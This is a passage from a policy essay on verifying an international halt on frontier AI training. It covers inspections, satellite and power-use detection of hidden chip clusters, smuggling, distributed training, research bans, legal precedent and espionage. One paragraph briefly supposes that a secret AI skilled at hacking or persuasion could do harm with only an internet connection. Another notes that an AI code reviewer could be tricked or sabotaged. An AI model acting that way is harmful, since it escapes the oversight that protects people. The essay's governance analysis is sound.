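| Trusted cluster | Pass or fail | Weights and conversations, if the building is secure | Still to be built and tested |
| Chip functions | A signed report, possibly just yes or no | Model and data | Partly available, but not secure against a hostile state |

Inspectors probably wouldn't need all seven. Slow links would rule out a training run across the whole building, and fingerprints with sampled re-runs would make it hard to use or remove a forbidden model. Together, these measures could plausibly detect the training of a new frontier model without showing inspectors any conversations. They would be much less reliable at detecting the use of a few dozen chips over months to improve an existing model. An agreement that bans such improvements would need better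 sensors, or people with a right to look at the company's code.

### If the tools aren't ready

Sending people to inspect is a less polished substitute for all the technical layers. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, David (in Somerville) (2026) expects that if governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to close data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check compliance. Verification tools would then allow the data centers to restart. David (in Somerville) acknowledges not being an expert, but this expectation fits both the MIRI agreement's rule on closing facilities that inspectors can't check and the state of the prototypes.

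Inspectors can't fully replace sensors, because a person standing next to a server can't see what it is computing. They can watch the cables and doors, sit beside engineers who start new jobs, and read the code before it runs. But they would also learn much that hashes and power readings don't reveal, including the building's security arrangements, the engineers' names and the company's plans. Keeping one American and one Chinese inspector on duty around the clock takes about ten people per site, or nearly a thousand for the 96 data centers on Epoch AI's list, not counting the people needed to read code.

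Switching chips off is the least revealing option. An unplugged server draws no power, and a seal on the rack shows whether anyone has reconnected it, so inspectors don't need to see any of the company's secrets. The company could switch off only the chips it doesn't need, which would leave less idle capacity for hidden training. But if it had to switch off all 10,000 because inspectors lacked a good enough sensor, its customers would lose the chatbot.

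Better tools may arrive fairly soon. According to Amodo, Lucid is running a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes the results, including failures. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these methods at the *AViD Workshop 2026*. But the largest physical test so far covers a rack or a few servers, and the company in the example has about 1,250.

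### More sensors than the IAEA has cameras

The nearest existing equivalent is the International Atomic Energy Agency's nuclear safeguards system. In the late 2010s the agency had roughly 1,400 surveillance cameras and more than 23,000 seals in place, and it applied safeguards at around 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. AI verification would cover a similar number of sites, given an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts.

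Inspectors could need far more equipment than the IAEA uses. One sensor on each eight-chip server would mean 1,250 sensors for the chatbot company alone, almost as many as the cameras the IAEA had worldwide. The 20 million AI chips that Epoch AI counted would need 2.5 million sensors, and putting one seal on each server would take over a hundred times the IAEA's total number of seals. Watching traffic at the edge of each data center would take far fewer devices, which is a strong practical argument for doing that rather than watching every chip.

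Nuclear inspectors also have an easier job than data center inspectors once the equipment is in place, because a sealed container of uranium can sit untouched for years and a camera only has to show that nobody opened it. Servers keep computing after they are sealed, and their owners have to be able to change what they compute every day.

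## Could a hidden training cluster be found?

Sensors and repeated computations could verify a declared data center, but inspectors can't use them at one they don't know about. A government or company that wanted to break the MIRI agreement could run its declared chips as promised and train a forbidden model somewhere else.

The chance of finding that other site depends mostly on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten examine what would distinguish clusters of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 H100-equivalents from ordinary buildings. They count only data-center AI chips, not gaming chips, and ask what is technically possible rather than what the law or the host country would allow. They first assume nobody is trying to hide the site.

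### Cooling equipment seen from above

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the owner has to get out of the building. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts, enough to need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. The cluster can fit into about 2,000 square metres, and buildings that small rarely have such equipment. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A row of towers next to a small building is therefore a good reason to look more closely.

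A cluster of 1,000 chips can use air-cooled chillers, the long boxes found on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits into a 12-metre container and can be cooled by a type of air-conditioning unit found in 43% of American commercial buildings. Drones and aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites, from better angles, but clusters this small have no unusual features to photograph. Drones and aircraft also have to fly over the country, either with permission or secretly.

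| H100-equivalents | Power | Cost of the chips | Cooling | Visible from above if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | $3 billion | Towers or large chillers | Yes |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | $300 million | Towers or large chillers | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | $30 million | Like a hospital's | Much harder |
| 100 | 100 kW | $3 million | Ordinary air conditioning | No |
| 16 | 16 kW | $500,000 | Nothing distinctive | No |

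(The costs assume the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s and leave out the building.)

The conclusion that satellites can find data centers down to about 10,000 chips rests on one open study. Joshua Clymer built a classifier that recognizes data centers, and it found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and none of the four below. The largest of those four was 3.2 megawatts, so the test didn't cover sites between 3.2 and 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort might reveal smaller sites, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities that don't appear in published research. But the true limit is probably not much lower, because cooling towers are only economical above 5 to 10 megawatts. Scher and colleagues give the same limit for satellites.

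Recognizing a known data center in a picture is easier than searching a country for an unknown one. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce about a thousand false leads, and somebody would have to check each one.

### Electricity and other signals

Most commercial buildings use much less electricity at night, whereas a busy data center draws a high, steady load day and night. So do smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the country, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. A 10-megawatt cluster would look much like one of them in a utility's records. A 100-kilowatt cluster would be hard to distinguish from millions of mid-size commercial customers.

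None of this works unless the utility hands over its records, which a cheating government would hardly allow. A site that generates its own power might not appear in those records. Koopmanschap and Barten note that American policy may make self-powered data centers normal, in which case the lack of a grid connection wouldn't be suspicious.

Electricity records are still useful when combined with satellite images. An ordinary-looking warehouse with the power bill of a small factory is odd, even if neither the building nor the bill would attract attention by itself. Koopmanschap and Barten treat these two signals as independent. That seems fair when nobody is hiding anything, but someone careful enough to disguise the cooling will probably think to hide the electricity use too.

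Ground sensors can pick up noise, electromagnetic emissions, and vibration from fans and compressors. The sensors have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a country. They may be most useful for underground clusters, which cameras can't see, although the operators could defeat them by damping the vibrations. Intercepting internet traffic is less promising, because the heavy traffic in a training run passes between chips inside the cluster, and what crosses the outside connection can be as ordinary as a software update.

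### Following the money

Purchase records can lead investigators to clusters far too small to see in satellite images. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, combined Chinese government records with Southeast Asian trade data and company records. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The sellers had bundled the chips into much larger contracts. C4ADS also identified 50 shipments of restricted chips that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. These shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or around 450 chips at about $30,000 each.

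These finds are impressive for an organization that cannot demand anyone's files, but they are a very small part of the trade. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of all the computing capacity in the country. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000. If the median is right, more than half of the smuggled capacity left no public evidence.

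Many of those chips are probably in ordinary Chinese data centers and hidden only from American officials. Even so, 660,000 chips would be enough for 66 clusters of 10,000. The smuggling happened while the United States was trying to prevent it, although its export controls were much weaker than the tracking MIRI proposes.

Payments for larger clusters should be easier to notice. A private company would struggle to hide a $300 million purchase of 10,000 chips from its bank, auditors and suppliers, but a government could put the same amount in a secret military budget. A $500,000 purchase of 16 chips would stand out less, since a business might spend about that much on a few trucks.

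### People who know

Someone has to build the site, maintain the servers and run the training. The more people this takes, the likelier it is that one of them will tell. Suppose each person who knows about a cluster has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, regardless of what the others do. The chance that at least one report gets out is then:

- about 5% with 5 people;
- about 39% with 50 people;
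- over 99% with 500 people.

The 1% figure is invented, and it could be much too high for a secret government project. A state can choose people it trusts, watch them, hide the building's purpose from most of them, and punish their families if they talk. A start-up that hides chips from its own government can do very little of this. Human sources therefore look more promising against companies than governments, and against large projects than small ones. They are also the only method in this section that could reveal what a cluster is for, since a technician may know which model the chips are training.

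### What changes when the owner hides it

Active concealment makes all of these methods less reliable. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could then rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites near the upper end would be hard to conceal. A site with 100,000 chips would need as much power as a town, and the chips would cost about $3 billion. Builders would also have to dig, pour concrete and bring in heavy equipment before the site could run.

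The evidence for this range is thinner than for the limit without concealment. No one tested it by having one team hide a data center and another look for it, and Koopmanschap and Barten list concealment among the questions that need more work. Their other limit on hidden sites comes from counting chips. They expect roughly one million chips to remain unaccounted for, so a hidden cluster could not be much larger than that. This is reassuring only if a hidden cluster of that size would be tolerable.

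If inspectors track new chips from the factory, a hidden cluster should shrink over time, because its owner can't replace chips that fail. Algorithmic progress would counteract this by letting the remaining chips do more.

### Between 16 chips and 10,000

The MIRI agreement requires owners to register clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, but satellites may miss clusters below about 10,000 even if nobody hides them. The smallest cluster that satellites can reliably detect is therefore roughly 600 times the registration threshold.

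A hidden cluster could do a lot of forbidden training in that gap. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 10,000 chips would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in about 1.2 days. In a year, they could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 300 times the limit. A satellite might pass over the site only a few times before the first illegal model was finished, and an analyst would still have to notice the building.

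The gap is much less serious under a higher limit. The same 10,000 chips would need more than three years to reach the 10²⁷ FLOP limit in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, which would give foreign governments time to photograph the site, debate what it was and ask to inspect it. They would have 12 days under the 10²⁵ FLOP limit in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. A government that wants to rely mostly on satellites should probably ask for a higher limit and accept that it would allow more capable models.

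With a limit as low as MIRI's, satellites can miss illegal clusters, so people have to find them. If a private group hides 1,000 chips from its own government, the police have to find them, using the sales records and undercover buyers that the MIRI agreement already expects of each country. If the government itself is hiding the chips, its police won't look, and other countries have to rely on their own intelligence, informants, records of missing chips, and the right to demand a challenge inspection.

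Without a lead, inspectors would be unlikely to find a hidden cluster. If it were in one of 10,000 plausible buildings, 18 random visits a year, the New START quota, would give them about a 1 in 550 chance of finding it each year. To have a good chance, they would have to enter thousands of hospitals, warehouses and offices a year, and almost all of the owners would be innocent. If a tip narrowed the list to three buildings, they could visit all three well within the quota. The right to inspect is therefore much more useful to a country with good informants, and tips are more useful when inspectors can act on them before the chips are gone.

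### Training spread over many sites

A search for large buildings could miss a large training run that uses distributed training, in which many small sites each work on a different part of the data and combine their results over the internet. None of the sites needs a cooling tower, and each can hold few enough chips to stay below the registration threshold.

The MIRI agreement's definition of a cluster already covered such networks, but the rule was hard to enforce. An inspector who found a dozen chips in an office couldn't easily show that they belonged to a larger network, and the owner could deny it.

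MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes also requiring registration for any set of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The old rule measured only computing speed, so it allowed more chips at each site if they had a lot of memory for their speed. According to MIRI, the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and would require five times as many sites.

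These figures come from a simulator that extends results from published experiments to scales nobody has tried. MIRI released them in April in a summary of a forthcoming report, so outsiders had little to check. The direction of the effect is easy to believe, since a model that doesn't fit on one site's chips has to be split between sites, which slows training. The exact factors could change a good deal if researchers find better ways to train over slow connections.

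Some law-abiding owners would also lose their exemption. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 but has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the memory limit allows only nine of them. A university group with two standard H200 servers (16 chips) was exempt under the old definition but would have to register under the new one.

MIRI thinks a distributed project would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians, and would be very unlikely to keep them all secret. An informant or an inspection at one site might expose the rest. This argument is fairly convincing for a frontier-scale model. Such a project might have enough chips, since 20,000 sites with ten chips each would use 200,000, a fifth of the million that might be unaccounted for. But it would have to hide the leases, deliveries and power bills for all those sites, and keep a very large number of people quiet.

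The argument is weaker for a model only slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP, because training it would take far fewer chips and sites. Inspectors could hope to catch a distributed attempt to overtake the leading companies, but they might well miss a distributed training run that went just over the limit.

### Hidden but too small?

Some plans accept that a hidden project may exist and try to keep it from catching up. The AI Futures Project's Plan A is the most developed example. Its supplement on covert projects considers a scenario in which China starts diverting chips a year before a deal with the United States and both governments are competent. It estimates with 80% confidence that China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting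 for the chance that the project is discovered later.

These percentages are smaller than the roughly 5% that a million missing chips would be today, presumably in part because Plan A gives governments powers that researchers with public data lack. But the median hidden project is larger in absolute terms than anything Koopmanschap and Barten consider, because Plan A projects that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029.

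*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the plan, says the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is slightly above the top of the supplement's range. According to the essay, a project with that much hardware would need more than a decade to build an AI that gave its owner a decisive advantage.

It would take so long because researchers have to test ideas by training models, and a project with fewer chips can run fewer and smaller experiments. In one branch of the AI Futures Project's story, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while legal research and development has about 100 million, or 200 times as many. The hidden project can copy some of the algorithms that leak out of the legal one but not its chips, so Plan A tries to improve legal AI mainly by adding computing power, and holds back new algorithms.

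The estimate depends heavily on how much progress a given number of chips can produce, which nobody knows. A common rough guess is that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. On that guess, and at the slower H100 speed used earlier, 500,000 chips have the raw computing power of 200,000 brains. This gives some reason to doubt that a cluster of that size would be too small to matter, though it doesn't show that anyone could run 200,000 researchers on it with today's methods. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about hidden projects and remain quite uncertain.

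The same project would matter much more under MIRI's halt. With 500,000 chips, it would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 33 minutes. Legal developers would be forbidden to go any further, so they wouldn't be 200 times ahead of it, and within weeks the hidden project could have the most capable model in the world. MIRI's plan therefore depends on detecting projects that could go undetected under Plan A without making it fail.

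One advantage of a halt is that a secret AI would probably have fewer robots and automated factories to use, and without machines it can't do much to the outside world. Its owner might have to build them first, which other countries could notice. Plan A would fill the world with such machines, so a hidden AI that overtook the legal ones could be more dangerous. I would not put much weight on either argument if the AI is already good at hacking or persuasion, because it would then need only an internet connection.

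### What nuclear inspectors missed

Governments have looked for secret nuclear facilities for decades, and routine inspections have a poor record of finding them. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly checked the material Iraq had declared at Tuwaitha, the country's main nuclear research center. After the war, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a large secret program to enrich uranium, partly at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings they hadn't inspected.

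The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in countries that accept it. Later discoveries still depended heavily on outsiders:

- In 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group publicly revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz.
- In 2007, Israel bombed a building in the Syrian desert that the agency later judged was very likely a reactor. American intelligence officials said that construction had begun around 2001.
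- In 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with what it said were 2,000 centrifuges. The hall was at Yongbyon, one of the most closely photographed nuclear sites in the world.

The North Korean case is probably the closest parallel to a hidden AI cluster. Like a moderately sized data center, a centrifuge plant can fit inside an ordinary industrial building and gives off little that a satellite can detect.

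Inspectors did better when they could compare a declaration with physical evidence. In 1992, samples from North Korea's declared facilities suggested that it had separated more plutonium than it admitted. The equivalent for AI would be a chip register that doesn't match the factory's sales. But inspectors can swab for particles years after nuclear work, while a training run leaves no comparable trace once the owner has wiped the machines.

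Mauricio Baker, who led the six-layer study described earlier, reviewed the nuclear record in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) and is fairly optimistic. He thinks that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties of verifying AI agreements could be reduced to ones that nuclear arms control managed successfully. His analysis concentrates on AI development that needs thousands of specialized chips, so it is less reassuring about a cluster of 100 chips.

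Other countries also had more time to respond to nuclear programs. Iran announced its first low-enriched uranium from Natanz in April 2006, more than three years after the exiles had exposed the plant, and would still have needed much more work to make a weapon. One illegal training run wouldn't necessarily produce a dangerous AI either, but a cluster of 10,000 chips could break MIRI's limit the day after its owner switched it on.

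## Would researchers and software have to be watched too?

The MIRI agreement lets anyone own up to 16 chips without registering them. Better training methods would make those chips, and any hidden cluster, more useful, so the agreement restricts some AI research as well as large training runs. To enforce the research restrictions, governments would have to watch people and what they write, in addition to machines.

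### Why limit research at all?

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and normally a bad idea. But they argue that without such restrictions, AI would keep getting more capable under a FLOP limit, because better methods get more out of the same computation, by a factor of about three a year on the estimate they use. Progress can also come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. After another jump of that size, 16 exempt chips could do the work of about 115. A new approach to AI might need far fewer chips than today's methods.

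Limits on chips would do little to stop small experiments. Peter Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, estimated the computing used to develop the new methods behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the methods took less than the capacity of eight H100s, or around 10²¹ FLOP, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). An owner can keep twice that many chips unregistered, and a training run needs approval only at ten times that size. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) concludes that only very tight compute caps would dramatically slow this kind of progress, and that governments would probably need legal measures too.

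Many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, though, and Scher points out that researchers need far more chips to find out which. A secret group without those chips might have plenty of ideas but no good way to tell which would work in a large model. How much this would slow the group down isn't publicly known.

MIRI's researchers have sometimes treated a research ban as optional. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis describe a worldwide moratorium on making new AI chips and call limits on research a helpful extension that may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades. But in *The Closing Window* (2026), Barnett says governments would probably need some limits on research for any restraint lasting more than a few months. The moratorium plan seems to assume that research would slow considerably without new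 chips. If that assumption is right, governments could stop chip production and leave researchers mostly alone, which would be much less intrusive for them.

### What Articles VIII and IX ask for

Article VIII of the MIRI agreement restricts research that would:

- significantly improve general-purpose AI, or greatly reduce the computation needed to train it;
- let someone train superintelligence outside monitored facilities or evade the FLOP limits;
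- improve the manufacture of AI chips;
- make the design of AI chips faster or more efficient.

An international office, the Research Controls division, would sort this work into controlled research, which could continue under monitoring, and banned research. Governments would have to prevent banned research on their territory, and could not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would stay legal.

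Researchers may not know whether their own work is banned. Suppose engineers at a hospital are building a model that reads scans, and discover how to train it on a tenth of the usual data. The method is legal if it works only for scans, but may be banned if it also works for language models. The obvious way to find out whether it does is to try it on a language model.

Article IX requires a secure way to report accidents like this. But the reports go to the Research Controls division, where every member state has a representative. Unless the division tightly limits who sees them, a discovery considered too dangerous for a hospital to have could reach every government in the agreement.

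The domestic agencies enforcing these rules would also have to get to know researchers in neighbouring fields and explain the rules to them. Governments could check on each other using interviews, employment records and auditors.

American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do restricted research or who work close to it. The interviewee's own government may oversee the interview, which gives some protection against bullying and other misconduct by foreign officials. But somebody who knew about a secret state project would be very unlikely to mention it in front of that state's representative.

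Tracking employment reveals less, since knowing a person's employer tells you little about what they do at work. But the tracking could last a very long time, because Article IX sets no limit on how long people stay on the list after leaving the field.

Auditors from the United States and China could also work permanently inside high-risk organizations, such as former AI developers. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, but those inspectors work for the US government. An auditor from a rival country would get to know an organization's staff and learn which of them were unhappy enough to be recruited as spies.

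### Which researchers?

The number of people under observation depends on who counts as a researcher. Scher and colleagues estimate the size of several groups. The table's last column adds a rough calculation of the staff needed to interview everyone twice a year, assuming that each pair of officials, one American and one Chinese, conducts 200 interviews a year.

| Group | Estimated size | Pairs of interviewers |
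|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier AI | Hundreds | 5 (for 500 people) |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | 50 |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | 700 |
| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | 10,000 |
| People with basic technical AI knowledge | Millions or tens of millions | 100,000 (for 10 million people) |

The estimate of 5,000 starts from the 2,708 people credited on six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher and colleagues then rounded up to cover companies that don't publish contributor lists. For the smallest group, they quote the head of an Amazon research lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant computing budget. The figures are from 2025, and the companies have probably hired since.

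Watching a few hundred people would be feasible and would leave nearly everyone else alone. Barnett thinks a government would struggle to recruit top researchers into a secret program without anyone noticing. Something similar happened in 1942, when the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. Under a research ban everybody would stop publishing, so governments would have to look for secret projects in employment records instead. A short list of researchers would also go out of date, because a state that wanted to cheat could train promising graduates who weren't on it.

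If 5,000 people had to be monitored, most of the monitoring could take place inside a few dozen companies. With 70,000, it would extend to universities in many countries and to students who have never trained a large model, and people could be put on an international register for attending certain conferences.

Nobody could usefully interview ten million people. A government that wanted to cover them would have to monitor their computers and messages automatically, which is mass surveillance by any ordinary definition. Even this might miss the hardest case, which is a new approach to AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that one might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware, and those researchers may have no connection with today's AI companies.

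Lists of people would also matter much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher lists 28 measures that governments could use to check compliance with a research ban, without taking a position on exactly what the ban should cover. He groups the measures by target and ranks those in each group by priority.

| Target | Measures | Highest priority | Lowest priority |
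|---|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers | Sting operations |
| Declared high-risk organizations | 12 | Code review by AI | Controlled workplaces |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods | Allowing only approved models |
| Spread of AI systems and knowledge | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research | Securing algorithms and data |

The order is an informal judgment of effectiveness and drawbacks, including loss of privacy, so it doesn't run from least to most intrusive. Scher doesn't rate privacy separately. He describes whistleblowing as minimally invasive, but warns that some of the other measures would need extremely careful design to prevent political repression, surveillance overreach or the suppression of legitimate research.

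Software that monitors researchers' work devices ranks third among the 12 measures for declared organizations. Keeping records and handing them over on request ranks tenth, presumably because it provides weaker evidence, although Scher thinks organizations would probably find it more palatable than resident auditors. A government that started at the top of the list would adopt some of the more intrusive measures first. Controlled workplaces, which are secure rooms where researchers can't bring their own phones or computers, are at the bottom.

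To detect covert projects, Scher favours whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. He suggests paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also lists lie detectors. The CIA and the National Security Agency test all their staff with polygraphs, although scientists haven't established that they are reliable for screening. A test that wrongly flagged 5% of honest people would put 250 of the 5,000 company researchers under suspicion, or 3,500 of the 70,000 conference attendees.

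An AI program could read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations, which could reveal less to inspectors than any human auditor would. Inspectors would still need to know that the program had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked or sabotaged it. A similar program could check whether training runs on declared chips used methods unknown before the ban. That would stop a secret group from using a large declared cluster to train with a method it had developed on a few hidden chips. It wouldn't help if the group did its training on hidden chips too.

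Making the research illegal may be the most effective measure. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law and investors would leave. He calls the figure speculative. If effort is proportional to the number of people, the equivalent of 50 to 500 of the 5,000 company researchers would still be working, and only a few hundred people are thought to be critical now.

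### Can a government make an idea secret?

In the United States, much of what Article VIII bans is speech, and a treaty can't override the First Amendment. Courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) finds that the Constitution significantly constrains the government's power to license AI models and classify AI research. The MIRI team that supervised the project calls the paper a starting point, because constitutional law is outside the team's expertise.

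Nuclear secrecy is the nearest precedent for a ban on ideas. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons design is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out alone. This "born secret" rule has had one direct test in court, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works.

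Morland said his information was already public. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a federal district judge in Wisconsin disagreed and blocked the article. The judge found ideas in it that he could not find in the public material, and thought that selecting and combining the rest had taken skill. He accepted that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but believed the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all," while people could later repair the damage to press freedom from a mistaken ruling against the magazine.

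Supporters of a research ban could make the same argument about superintelligence. But the order didn't keep the secret for long. The defendants returned to the district court in Wisconsin and argued that the article's three key concepts were already public. Other newspapers then published the information and the government gave up, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The magazine ran the article in November 1979, eight months after the judge blocked it. No higher court ever decided whether the born secret rule is constitutional.

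AI research would be harder to keep secret. A country that had read Morland's article still needed an advanced industry to build a bomb, whereas anyone with eight chips could try out a newly published training method within days. Such easy testing makes publication more dangerous, but it also lets many more people rediscover a method the government has suppressed. The danger would also be harder to prove, because everyone in the courtroom in 1979 knew that hydrogen bombs worked, while a judge in an AI case would have to predict what a method might eventually lead to.

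Cryptography is a closer match, since universities and private companies did much of the work. Until 1996 the United States controlled encryption software under its arms export rules. Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student, sued for the right to publish it without a licence. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protected his source code, the version that programmers read and write, and that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint. The opinion isn't binding, because the court withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech, but said that judges should also consider what the code can do.

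People got around the export controls even before the courts weakened them. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code in books, exported the books legally and scanned them abroad. The controls also restricted less than Article VIII does, because Americans could use encryption and discuss it among themselves.

American courts accept some restrictions on speech for national security. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban training for designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful skills, without proof that an attack was imminent. The ruling concerned help to particular foreign groups, so it is only partly relevant to a scientist publishing for the world. An American research ban would probably be easier to defend in court if it stopped people from running certain experiments than if it stopped them from publishing or teaching.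 The government could therefore hold back new findings that depend on large experiments more easily than ideas that someone can test on a few chips.

### Could governments pay researchers to do something else?

After the Soviet Union collapsed, other governments worried that its weapons scientists would take jobs with countries that wanted nuclear weapons. The International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, kept these scientists employed in peaceful research and in contact with colleagues abroad. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for tracking employment and for rewarding people who stay away from dangerous work.

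Grants are much less intrusive than interviews and auditors, and they give researchers a reason to stay in touch. Modest grants could persuade the Soviet scientists because they had lost much of their income, but AI researchers would be more expensive. If governments paid 5,000 of them $1 million a year each, an invented figure, that would cost $5 billion a year. This is about the price of 160,000 H100s in 2025, and quite affordable for a coalition that includes the United States and China. But paying researchers wouldn't prove that they aren't doing banned research in the evenings, so governments would probably still want some interviews.

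Scientists have occasionally restricted their own research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines that prohibited especially risky experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They could identify those experiments in advance. AI researchers would find that harder, because an improvement may look harmless until someone applies it to a larger model.

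### Code and weights that people already have

Governments can't recall published methods or code, because people worldwide have copies. The MIRI agreement is therefore meant to stop new methods instead. For training runs that need approval, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods, such as those on a fixed list. A company that wanted to keep using its own unpublished methods would presumably have to disclose them to get them on the list.

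Model weights are just as easy to copy. Barnett puts the weights of a leading open model at around one terabyte, which fits on a cheap hard drive. They also fit into the memory of 16 H100s, so an owner could run such a model on chips that nobody has to register, even though training it may have taken 10,000 chips or more.

Keeping a model private doesn't fully solve the problem. During training, a developer copies the weights onto many chips and saves earlier versions. If governments later decided the model was too dangerous to keep, the developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Inspectors would have to keep watching the developer in case it used the model or moved it elsewhere, and someone might have taken a copy before the inspectors arrived.

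Governments could still ban new releases and order websites to take down the weights. This would stop most casual users, but not people who already had the files or knew someone who did. American courts haven't decided whether weights count as speech. Weights may well get less protection than source code, since they are billions of numbers that people don't use to explain ideas.

Chips in declared facilities could also be set to run only models on an approved list. Scher compares this to the copy protection on films and music, which has a poor record. The restriction also wouldn't affect unregistered chips. To find the remaining copies, the police would have to search private computers for files that an owner can easily encrypt or rename.

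The MIRI agreement lets people keep today's open models, which makes sense as long as those models can't cause a catastrophe or do much AI research. If someone released a model that could, Barnett thinks governments would have to monitor even the small clusters able to run it, which might have only a few chips. The university groups and small companies that the agreement now exempts would then need inspectors too.

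## Could espionage replace agreed inspections?

Inspections, interviews and resident auditors all require a government to let foreigners in. A government might prefer to keep them out and rely on its own intelligence agencies to monitor the other side. Those agencies use satellites and other national technical means, but also spies and hackers, whom arms-control treaties rarely mention.

### The case for spying

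An intelligence agency doesn't need permission from the country it watches, so it can watch countries that refuse to join an agreement. It also exists already, whereas an AI inspectorate would have to hire and train its staff. A cheater who knows which sites inspectors may visit can break the rules elsewhere, but usually doesn't know what a foreign agency has noticed.

Article X of the MIRI agreement relies heavily on national intelligence services. Each member uses its own to check the others, within international law, and the United States and China each run a separate verification effort. The technical body has no intelligence service of its own. Scher and colleagues think giving it one would be unprecedented, and also unnecessary because any government that feared superintelligence would already be watching for it.

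Iraq shows the limits of spying. After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons program. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), outsiders discovered it only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law happened to defect after a family dispute. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programs, but in 2002 American agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that they were still running. The agencies knew Iraq was good at hiding things, so the lack of direct evidence didn't surprise them. The United States invaded the next year and found no such programs.

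Spies can sometimes prove that a country is cheating, but proving that it is complying is much harder. A government that expects its rival to hide AI chips could wrongly conclude that an empty warehouse contains them.

### Evidence that is hard to use

Suppose a Chinese technician tells American intelligence about a hidden cluster. If the United States publishes the address, China may work out who talked. Carnegie and Carson call this sort of problem a disclosure dilemma. Revealing a violation can leave a state unable to detect the next one and make other countries less willing to comply.

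Governments sometimes share intelligence. In 1993 the United States showed the governing board of the International Atomic Energy Agency satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. The photographs convinced the board, and the agency demanded a special inspection, but North Korea refused to let inspectors in.

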